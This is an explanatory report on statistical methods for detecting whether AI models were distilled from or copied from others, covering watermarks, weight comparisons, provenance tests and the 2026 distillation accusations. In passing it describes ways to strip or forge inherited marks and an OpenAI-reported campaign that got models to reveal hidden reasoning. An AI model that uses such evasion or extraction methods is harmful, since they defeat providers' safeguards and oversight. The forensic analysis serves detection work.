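Suppose the proxy assigns probability 0.60 to "cloudy" and 0.08 to "damp", which are both favored, and 0.30 to "overcast", which is not. The total probability of favored tokens is $L = 0.68$. The adjustment is 0.60 × 0.32, or about 0.19, for "cloudy", about 0.03 for "damp", and about −0.20 for "overcast". The largest adjustments go to likely words, which a student will have many chances to learn and use.

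The new method also barely changes the probabilities of nearly certain tokens. Suppose one unfavored token has a probability of 0.999 and a single favored token has the remaining 0.001. An ordinary watermark with $\delta = 6$ would multiply the favored token's odds by about 400 and raise its probability to 29%, which would often produce an error. If the proxy and the teacher agree on the probabilities, the new method with $\lambda = 140$ would raise the favored token's probability only to about 0.13%.

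The test measures the average probability $g$ that the student gives to favored tokens after $n$ contexts with different endings. If only the student's text is available, $g$ is the share of sampled tokens that are favored. The p-value is at most $\exp(-2n(g-\gamma)^2)$. With 10,000 contexts, half the vocabulary favored ($\gamma = 0.5$) and $g = 0.52$, the bound is about 0.0003. The normal approximation would give a value ten times smaller, so the bound understates the evidence of distillation.

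In the main mathematics experiment, the teacher was a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the proxy was a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student was either the same Qwen model or a Llama model of similar size. The researchers measured error rates by training 100 students on marked answers to grade-school word problems and 100 on unmarked ones. They chose strengths for the two methods that made the teacher about equally accurate, at 67% with the new method and 66% with the ordinary watermark.

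In the hardest version of the test, the student was the Llama model, the investigator had only its text, and the test used newly generated answers instead of those in its training data. The new method detected 55% of marked students at a threshold that flagged none of the 100 unmarked ones, while the ordinary watermark detected 24%. Even this version was easier than a real investigation, because it used the same questions as the training.

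The mark also makes the teacher less accurate. In the researchers' example with a weaker mark, $\lambda = 64$, the teacher answered about 80% of the problems correctly. Strengthening the mark enough for the error-rate trial lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and at $\lambda = 384$ accuracy fell to about 40%. Few providers would accept this for all their customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only responses to requests that look like distillation, which resembles the US agencies' advice to alter responses to suspected distillers. But a distiller who escapes suspicion on some accounts would collect a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and in the experiments detection weakened as the marked share fell.

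In August 2026, independent researchers proposed tying the mark to the teacher's internal activity. They selected 32 artificial neurons and trained the teacher so that, when one of them was active, some of 256 chosen tokens became slightly more likely and others less likely. The test compares the student's probabilities with the real pattern and with 1,000 random ones. In a trial on one pair of Qwen models, the test identified a student that had learned from the teacher's token probabilities. A student trained only on text, as most unauthorized distillers' models are, did not meet the researchers' threshold, with p-values of 0.01 and 0.04.

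### Marks in habits and scores

A mark can also be a habit of conversation or reasoning. *Asking Back* (2026) tests whether conversational habits pass from a Llama teacher to students from three other model families. The students were base models, because a model already trained as an assistant might show similar habits without having learned them from the teacher. The same problem would arise in a real case, since most suspects are assistants. The teacher's owner could reduce this problem by choosing habits at random from a large set of unusual ones.

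Reasoning traces offer more room for such marks. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting the teacher's traces so that a student trained on them inherits a signature. The aim is to detect this signature reliably, with few false positives and almost no loss of accuracy in either model.

*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the mark in the scores of a teacher that only grades the student. Over many attempts, the student learns a planted preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The mark passed to different students on different tasks and remained detectable after further training. If this works outside the laboratory, it would detect training on a teacher's scores, which every test for the teacher's text would miss.

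### How well marks survive

How strongly a student inherits the mark depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the favored ones. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on 200,000 marked question-and-answer pairs from GLM-4-9B. They then counted favored tokens in million-token batches of the student's text.

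| Preceding tokens used | Constant-bias watermark: median p-value | SynthID-Text: median p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{-25978}$ | $10^{-4027}$ |
| One | $10^{-2536}$ | $10^{-886}$ |
| Two | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Longer sequences repeat less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn what follows each one. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark depends on "a few words that come before". If that means two or more tokens, simple counting might not detect the watermark even in a student trained entirely on Claude's text.

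Training on more than one teacher also weakens the marks. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers with different watermarks, the p-value for the constant-bias watermark rose from about $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-8}$, and the one for SynthID-Text rose from about $10^{-10}$ to 0.003. They also showed that a deliberate distiller could remove the inherited marks with little or no loss of performance. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a competent developer who expected the test did not distill the teacher.

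A newer method from Meta detects some marks that counting misses. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) have the teacher answer a set of questions under its real key, then under 999 decoy keys that it never used with customers. For each set of answers, they use a separate small model to compute a gradient, the direction its weights would have to move to make those answers more likely. They do the same with the student's answers and remove the directions common to unmarked models, which mostly reflect the subject matter. They then rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the student's. If the real key comes first, the p-value is 0.001.

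The main trial covered 1,200 students built on 24 base models, all trained on mathematical reasoning from one teacher. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new method detected 79% of students with the shortest window of preceding tokens and 45% with the longest. The counting test, which also used only the students' text, detected 29% with the shortest window and 1.3% with the longest. Most of the students the new method missed had barely learned the mathematics. The new method also worked with SynthID-Text. In a separate trial with the longest window, it detected 96% of students at a 1% false positive rate, while counting detected 8%.

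All those students trained only on marked text. When Chang and colleagues varied the share of marked text, using the longest window, detection was no better than chance at 10% or less and passed 90% only once three-quarters of the text was marked. The test also has to cover the subject the student learned from the teacher. When students had learned mathematics from the teacher, tests on programming or conversation found almost no sign of it. Sander and colleagues had found a similar effect with languages. Their test of a student trained on marked English text gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$ in English, but between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-2}$ in four other languages.

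Further training has mixed effects on detection. After additional reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues still detected every student at a 5% false positive rate. After additional fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text, they detected only 1% or 2% at a 1% false positive rate, which is about chance. A test using the student's token probabilities and the distiller's own training text still detected the mark in 82% to 97% of those students, but an investigator would rarely have both. In older experiments by Sander and colleagues, where only 10% of the original training data was marked, a second round of training on human conversations weakened the p-value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. That test also used token probabilities, which again look like much more durable evidence than text alone.

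### Forged and second-hand marks

Text that the teacher didn't write can still carry its mark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) trained models to write watermarked text by themselves and warned that an attacker could use such a model to imitate another company's watermark and damage that company's reputation. A saboteur could also spread forged text in public datasets, so that developers who never used the teacher would appear to have copied it. The same thing could happen without malice if a developer trained on text from one of the teacher's students. The learned marks faded when the models were trained further on normal text, so they may weaken with each step from one model to the next.

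An accuser could also produce a false match by trying many keys, whether or not they meant to cheat. The p-value is valid only if the provider chose the key without looking at the student's outputs. Someone who tried a million keys on a model that was never trained on the teacher's outputs would expect to find about one with a p-value of one in a million or lower. A provider can address this suspicion by depositing a cryptographic hash of the key with a third party before using it, which fixes the choice without revealing the key. The accused company's expert would still need the key, or a trusted intermediary, to repeat the test.

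Ordinary republication is probably a more common problem than forgery. Claude's marks apply worldwide, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a company could mark its own press releases just by having Claude clean them up. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. As this material accumulates on the web, developers will train on it without using Claude themselves.

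*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) defines the counting test's null hypothesis as the suspect having "never been in contact with the watermark". A tiny p-value is strong evidence against that, but it doesn't show whether the contact came through distillation or through marked text on the web. A smaller amount of marked web text would trigger a more sensitive test.

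The strength and location of the mark can help separate these explanations. A strong mark in long mathematical reasoning would be hard to attribute to press releases. A provider could also use a separate key for accounts it suspects of distillation. If another model inherited that key's mark, that would suggest it was trained on text from those accounts. Even then, the account holder might have published the text or passed it to another developer.

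None of these methods works on text the teacher generated before its owner planted a mark. Anthropic made its accusations in February 2026, six months before the first Claude models launched with the watermark. In August it was still working on adding the mark to older models. The US agencies' allegations reach back to late 2024. A student trained today on unmarked Claude text from 2025 would inherit no watermark from it.

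## Detecting reused weights

Comparing two models' weights requires no marks planted in advance, and it can produce much stronger evidence than most tests of a model's text. But it detects only weight reuse, so it can't establish that one model was distilled from another's outputs. At least one court, in Beijing, has ruled in a case about copied model parameters.

### Why copied weights leave stronger traces

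A developer who trains a model from scratch first sets its weights to random numbers, which training then adjusts. Many of the weights belong to layers of hidden units, small components that each respond to some pattern in the input. The random starting weights determine which unit comes to respond to which pattern, and training doesn't put the units in any standard order. Two models trained separately on the same text may therefore learn much the same patterns, but in unrelated positions. A fine-tuned copy of a model keeps the original positions and much of the fine detail in the weights.

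In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared training data makes two models' weights match. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, using the open OLMo design, on the same data in different orders and from different random starting weights. They compared the models at four points in training and got p-values from 0.03 to 0.93, about what unrelated models should produce. Training on the same data can give two models a similar style or similar mistakes, but it doesn't make their weights match.

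A student model that starts from its own random weights and learns from a teacher's answers does not inherit the teacher's arrangement of units, so Zhu and colleagues class the two models as independent. If a company accused of distillation publishes a weight comparison that finds no match, that is good evidence against weight reuse, but its model could still have been trained entirely on the teacher's text.

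### Testing whether two sets of weights are independent

Zhu and colleagues' test relies on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, and standard training methods treat all units alike. So if model A is independent of model B, the order of A's units should be no closer to B's than a random reshuffling of A's units would be.

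In the simplest version, the investigator makes $T$ shuffled copies of A and measures how similar each one is to B. If $k$ of the copies are at least as similar to B as the real A is, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{T + 1}.$$

With 99 shuffled copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. The copies serve as control models, and they take almost no compute to create because, unlike the controls in tests of training data, they don't have to be trained.

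A faster version pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B, using each unit only once and making the pairs as similar as possible overall. If $\pi(i)$ is the position in B of the partner of A's unit $i$, and the layer has $h$ units, the rank correlation between the two orders is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}.$$

Suppose a layer has five units. If A's units 1 to 5 pair, in order, with B's units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, $r$ is 0.9. If they pair with units 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, $r$ is −0.1. Five units would provide little evidence, but real layers have thousands, and the test combines the p-values from all the layers.

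The researchers tried their tests on 21 models with the same design as Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related by descent. The weight tests separated the related pairs from the others without error, and many of the p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount in its original training. Comparing token probabilities was much less reliable. By that measure, Llama 2 was further from its descendant CodeLlama than from two unrelated models.

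The investigator sets the false positive rate by choosing the threshold. At a threshold of 0.001, the test will flag one independent pair in 1,000. This guarantee requires assumptions about how only one of the two models was trained, so a developer who compares its own model with a suspect model doesn't have to trust the suspect model's developer.

Detection is less certain, because someone could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units of a fine-tuned copy, which doesn't reduce its performance. Zhu and colleagues designed a second, more robust test. In the Llama design and many others, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and up weights, and the model multiplies their results. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets together. The investigator runs the same text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by the gate results and once by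 the up results. The two pairings should agree if one model derives from the other, whatever order the units are in, but there is no reason to expect agreement if the models are unrelated.

The robust test doesn't give exact p-values, but its results on 141 pairs of independent models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be. On the related pairs, the results were again practically zero, and they remained so when the researchers replaced a layer of hidden units with a new one, twice as wide and trained from scratch to imitate the original.

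The robust test also works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which means cutting parts out of it. The test showed which of the larger model's layers Meta had probably kept, even though Meta had also reduced the hidden units in each from 14,336 to 8,192. The researchers also found shared parts in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid built partly from layers of Mistral's 7B model.

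A match doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. If two companies legally built on the same public model, their models would match. A match also doesn't show distillation, even when distillation took place. Zhu and colleagues' test linked DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from GPT-2, to its teacher. By their definition, training on text alone would not have created that link, so it is evidence that the developers also reused GPT-2's weights.

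All these tests need the weights of both models. An accuser has its own model's weights, but if the accused company offers its model only through an interface, the accuser has to rely on that model's answers.

### Comparing the suspect's answers with those of control models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only text. It assumes that a derived model will still answer like its parent, the model whose weights the developer started from. The investigator writes $T$ short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model would continue with "be". The investigator then compares the first token that the parent $f$ and the suspect $g$ produce for each prompt $x_j$:

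$$\mu = \frac{\text{number of prompts with the same first token}}{T}.$$

The agreement rate $\mu$ is the share of prompts on which the suspect model and its possible parent agree. No fixed value of $\mu$ would prove descent, because unrelated models often agree too. The investigator therefore also measures the suspect's agreement with control models, which should resemble the possible parent in purpose and ability but must not be ancestors of the suspect.

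Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the alleged parent 60% of the time and with the closest control 50% of the time. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives

$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 / 1000}} \approx 4.5,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about four in a million. The investigator repeats this for every control, using stricter thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005, the next below about 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test reports descent only if the parent beats every control.

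The researchers collected two sets of popular models from Hugging Face. The first had 100 models derived from ten general-purpose parents of one to four billion parameters. The second had 383 models derived from 57 smaller and more varied parents. In the table, precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

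| Prompts | Precision, first set | Recall, first set | Precision, second set | Recall, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts produced more false accusations, which is unusual for a statistical test. The extra prompts let the test detect smaller differences in agreement, and these often came from something other than descent, such as similar training data. In these trials, the test had to pick the parent from all the candidates. When the researchers instead named one suspected parent in advance, as an accuser would, precision was close to 100%.

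The results depended heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in the first set and below 10% in the second, which included specialized models for medicine and programming. If all the controls are general-purpose models, any two programming models will look suspiciously alike.

Even with sensible controls, the test can wrongly declare two models related. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, applied it to two Pythia models that one lab had trained separately on nearly the same data. The two agreed on 79.8% of prompts, whereas one of them agreed with a model fine-tuned from it on only 77.1%. The closest of Nikolić and colleagues' controls agreed with that model on 64.5%, so the test would have declared the two independent models related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. A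 control trained on the same data would have prevented the mistake, but investigators rarely have one.

A positive result also doesn't distinguish weight reuse from distillation. Chen and Du's test for distillation relies on token agreement too, so unusually high agreement could come from weight reuse, distillation, or both.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues test for traces of the order in which the parent was trained on its data. Language models memorize all their training data to some extent, but they memorize the most recent examples slightly better. A model fine-tuned from the parent inherits this pattern.

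Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. A model built independently of the parent is unaffected by that shuffle, so it can't systematically favor the examples that came late in it. The test is valid even if the independent model trained on exactly the same texts. Zhang and colleagues hold that convincing proof requires a random choice that could not have influenced an independently built model, and the shuffle meets this condition. Developers who keep a record of the order can therefore use it as a canary.

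To run the test, the parent's developer takes a random sample of $n$ training examples. For each example $x_i$, the developer records its position $t_i$ in the training order and the log-likelihood that the suspect $S$ assigns to it. As in Rawat and colleagues' test, the developer then subtracts the log-likelihood under a reference model $R$, here one that is known to be independent of the parent. The test statistic is the rank correlation

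$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_{\text{rank}}\big(\log p_S(x_i) - \log p_R(x_i),\; t_i\big).$$

If the suspect is independent of the parent's training, $\rho$ should differ from zero only by chance. The developer converts it to a p-value using

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}},$$

which measures how large the correlation is compared with random variation. The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the sample has to be large. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, $t$ is only about 1, which could easily be chance. With a million examples, it is about 10, and the p-value is below $10^{-23}$.

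The researchers tried the test on more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was around $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six. The clearest misses were three descendants of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Fine-tuning had made all three much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a developer who escaped the test this way would have a badly damaged model. Six models that had not trained on either Pythia order all had p-values above 0.1. The test also showed that a widely used Pythia model labeled as trained on deduplicated data had almost certainly trained on the original version.

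The signal can survive a lot of further training. The first OLMo model trained for another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and a test could still detect the order of the data in that first pass, with a p-value below $10^{-10}$. The test took 64 million tokens of queries, which would have cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. If the suspect's interface returns only text, the investigator can estimate the probabilities from sampled answers. In a trial on an OLMo model, one sample per prompt was enough for a p-value of 0.00016.

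The main obstacle is obtaining the training record. Usually only the parent model's developer has it, and few developers want to reveal what they trained on. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the training order of a harmless portion of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An accused company would also want proof that the accuser hadn't altered the record after seeing the suspect model's probabilities.

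This definition of independence, unlike Zhu and colleagues', may not count distilled students as independent. Training order slightly affects what the parent writes, so a student trained on the parent's text is not strictly independent of the parent's training. In principle, distillation could therefore produce a positive result. But the models in these trials had all inherited their parents' weights, and a pattern this faint in the parent would probably be much fainter in a model trained only on its answers.

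Kuditipudi and colleagues found traces of a model's training data order in the text it generated. With 12.8 million tokens from a Pythia model, their simpler method gave a median p-value of 0.0006. Another method, which takes more compute, repeats the last part of the parent model's training with the data reshuffled, then compares how well the original and retrained models predict the text. It needed only 640 tokens from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to reach a median p-value of about 0.001, although the results varied widely. If an accused company's training data ever became available, an accuser might use these methods to show that its own model generated some of that data.

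The three approaches cope differently with changes that a developer might make to a copied model:

| Change | Comparing weights | Comparing answers with controls | Using the training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detected even after 750 billion more tokens | Reduces agreement; the test misses some descendants | Usually detected, except in some badly damaged models |
| Pruning | The robust test can identify the layers that remain | Should matter only as far as the answers change | Should matter only as far as the probabilities change |
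| Merging with other models | Can reveal layers taken from another model | Should matter only as far as the answers change | The trials included models made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions |
| Reordering hidden units | Defeats the simple test but not the robust one | No effect | No effect |

### Looking for distillation in a model's routing

In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of distillation inside the model. Their method uses mixture of experts, a design in which some layers contain many small networks, or experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They argue that a student picks up its teacher's "structural habits" along with its answers, and that these habits show in the routing.

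They measure two habits. The specialization profile records how often the router chooses each expert for each kind of task, such as mathematics or programming. The collaboration profile records how often it chooses each pair of experts together. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so the method tries different ways of matching one model's experts to the other's and keeps the smallest distance. For specialization over $D$ kinds of task, this is

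$$d_{\text{spec}} = \min_{\Pi} \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} W_1(\Pi\, s_{T,d},\; s_{S,d}),$$

where $s_{T,d}$ and $s_{S,d}$ are the teacher's and student's profiles for task $d$, $\Pi$ is a renumbering of the experts, and $W_1$ measures how much of one profile would have to move to turn it into the other. The investigator averages this with the equivalent distance for collaboration. A smaller average suggests distillation.

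Reading a model's routing directly requires access to its weights and a mixture-of-experts design. When either was missing, the researchers trained a proxy, a mixture-of-experts model that imitates the original's answers to 280 prompts, and examined the proxy's routing. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as a closed teacher and always used a proxy for it. They read the students' routing directly in one experiment and built proxies for the students in the other, which therefore needed only text from the teacher and students.

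The reported accuracy was 94% with direct access to the students and 100% with text alone, but these figures come from nine pairs of students. In each pair, one student had learned from R1 and the other had not, and the method had to pick the distilled one. The 94% is an average over four subject areas. Counted by pairs, the method got eight of nine right, which random guessing would match or beat about 2% of the time. The style classifier of Sun and colleagues got seven right. The trial also gives no false positive rate for the ordinary case of testing a single model that may not have been distilled.

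It's also doubtful that the method detects inherited routing at all. The students were trained on R1's text, and neither they nor the proxies had access to its routing. In the text-only experiment, the distilled students must have been distinguished by their answers alone. The method may therefore be a complicated way of comparing text, which would also explain how it could do better without access to the students' weights.

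### The Pangu and Solar disputes

In two public disputes, the accusers relied on much simpler comparisons of weights. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on June 30, 2025. On July 4, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to Zhang (2025), in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, the paper reported a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters, the weights that control how a model draws on earlier tokens. The paper also cited a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

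Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also cited its innovations in the model's design. One of these, described in the Huawei team's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), sorts the experts into groups to spread work more evenly across chips. But a developer could put copied weights into a new design, so the design is weak evidence against copying.

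The copyright notice is equally weak evidence that Huawei reused Qwen's weights. It suggests that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but code and weights are separate, and developers often reuse open-source code legally. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had followed the relevant standards in referring to other open-source code. In the Llama 3-V case, by contrast, the evidence included both matching code and a rare skill learned from unpublished data.

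That left the correlation of 0.927, which means little without the same figure for unrelated models. A distribution shows how many parameters have each value but not which ones, so it leaves out the arrangement that makes other weight comparisons powerful. Unrelated models could have similar distributions just because their developers used similar designs and training methods. The dispute produced no clear answer. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder, a German AI news site, noted that the Wayback Machine still had a copy.

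The second dispute began on January 1, 2026, when Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean startup Sionic AI, accused another Korean company, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. The accusation was serious because Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to develop independent Korean models, and the first evaluation was due that month. KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalization weights, which rescale the signals passing through each layer.

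Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is a poor measure for comparing normalization weights, because they usually start at 1 and remain mostly positive. Suppose one model has the weights 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another has 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Their patterns are exact opposites, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. Subtracting each model's average first gives the Pearson correlation, which is −1.

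Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made a similar objection. He called the similarity a statistical illusion and said that normalization weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model, according to Asia Business Daily. He also said that Upstage had trained the model from scratch, and the company held a public verification meeting in Seoul. This dispute also involved licenses in the code. Kim replied that Upstage had used open-source code from Hugging Face to make the model easier to run, as the license allows, and had since corrected the credit, Digital Today reported.

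Sionic AI then repeated its analysis with proper comparisons in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It added Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft had developed independently, and INTELLECT-3, which another company had fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
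| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Fine-tuned from GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By Ko's original measure, Microsoft's model was even closer to GLM than Solar was. Including it from the start would have shown that the 96.8% figure was no evidence of copying. Comparing Solar and GLM layers from different depths would have raised the same doubt, because their average cosine similarity was 0.940, almost as high as the 0.950 for corresponding layers. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, each Solar layer should have matched its GLM counterpart much better than it matched GLM's other layers.

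Ordinary fine-tuning left the normalization weights of INTELLECT-3, the known descendant, almost unchanged, so the correlation of 0.01 is some evidence that Upstage did not fine-tune GLM. This evidence isn't conclusive, because INTELLECT-3 is only one example and someone hiding a copy could reset these few weights and retrain them. Sionic AI itself concluded that normalization weights alone are not enough to determine whether one model derives from another.

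The dispute ended within days. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that South Korea's science minister thanked both chief executives and that an official in the presidential office praised the "clean resolution". Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* describes industry calls for a scientific and transparent way to verify Korean models.

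The same kinds of control would have made the Pangu figure interpretable. HonestAGI's critics could have computed the attention statistic between Qwen and each of, say, 99 unrelated models of similar design. The p-value would have been 0.01 if none of them had reached 0.927, but the result would have been weak evidence of copying if several had. Testing known descendants of Qwen would have shown how high a real copy scores. Zhu and colleagues had published their robust test in February, five months before the dispute. It compares individual hidden units, even between models of different sizes, and might have settled the question more directly.

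## Usage records held by the teacher's provider

The main public accusations of 2026 are based on account records, not on tests of a student's text or weights. Anthropic and OpenAI examined the accounts used to prompt their models, concluded that many were used on behalf of Chinese developers, and published summaries of their findings.

### What an accuser has to prove

A charge that a company distilled a teacher into a named model depends on four claims:

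1. Someone sent requests to the teacher and received its answers.
2. The sender was working for the accused company.
3. The company kept the answers.
4. The company trained the named model on them.

The provider's logs record the requests and answers, but the provider has to link them to a company by inference, using evidence such as network addresses and payments. The company then stores the answers and trains on them on its own computers, where the provider normally can't see this happen.

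Doubts about each claim in the charge add up. Suppose an investigator is 99% sure that the requests took place. If they did, there is a 95% chance that the company sent them. If it sent them, there is a 90% chance that it kept the answers, and if it kept them, a 60% chance that it trained the named model on them. The probability that all four claims are true is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 51%.

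### The accusations and their figures

In February, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar allegations in a disclosure to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models". Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In April, the White House issued a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

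Anthropic then accused Alibaba of distillation in a June letter. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the alleged campaign from April 22 to June 5, and CyberScoop reported that it involved 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the table adds a daily average.

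| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods. If both are complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba sped up after the period the letter covers, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The counts depend on how Anthropic assigns accounts to companies, which it has described only in outline.

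Usage records also don't measure how much text went into training. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's exchanges in one ten-day stretch went to cleaning up text that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for research on model design. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

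If Anthropic is right about the forwarding, some tests of a student's text could give badly misleading results. An investigator who prompted Kimi through Moonshot's service might have received an answer from Claude, with Claude's style, mistakes and perhaps its name. That would look like overwhelming evidence of distillation, but it would be evidence of forwarding. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of forwarding requests too, from selected users of third-party coding tools. Investigators can avoid this problem by downloading the student's weights, where the developer has published them, and running the model independently.

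OpenAI's September 30 disclosure describes a much smaller campaign, whose operators got OpenAI's models to reproduce hidden reasoning as visible text. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the activity. An average of four prompts per user is far too few for a limit on each account's usage to catch, so OpenAI must have relied on what the prompts had in common. OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which means that the requests look like the start of distillation but leaves open whether anyone trained a model on the results.

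### Tracing accounts to a company

A provider first has to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, as if someone were spreading a single workload across them. This is good evidence that the accounts had a common operator, but it doesn't show who that operator was.

To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic cites network addresses, technical infrastructure, information from other companies, and request metadata, the data that accompanies a prompt. It says it used this metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company, and that metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. The strength of this evidence depends on details that Anthropic hasn't published. A researcher's full name in a file path would be strong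 evidence, but a city and job title could match many people.

Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The switch shows that someone was managing the accounts closely, but it is weak evidence that MiniMax was doing so, since many ordinary customers also want the newest model.

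Resellers make attribution much harder because one of their accounts may carry requests from several companies. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese users often go through proxy services that run large pools of accounts. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In its September report, Anthropic says that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In an unrelated case in the same report, an account that had drafted a grant application for virus research turned out to be a relay serving more than a dozen customers.

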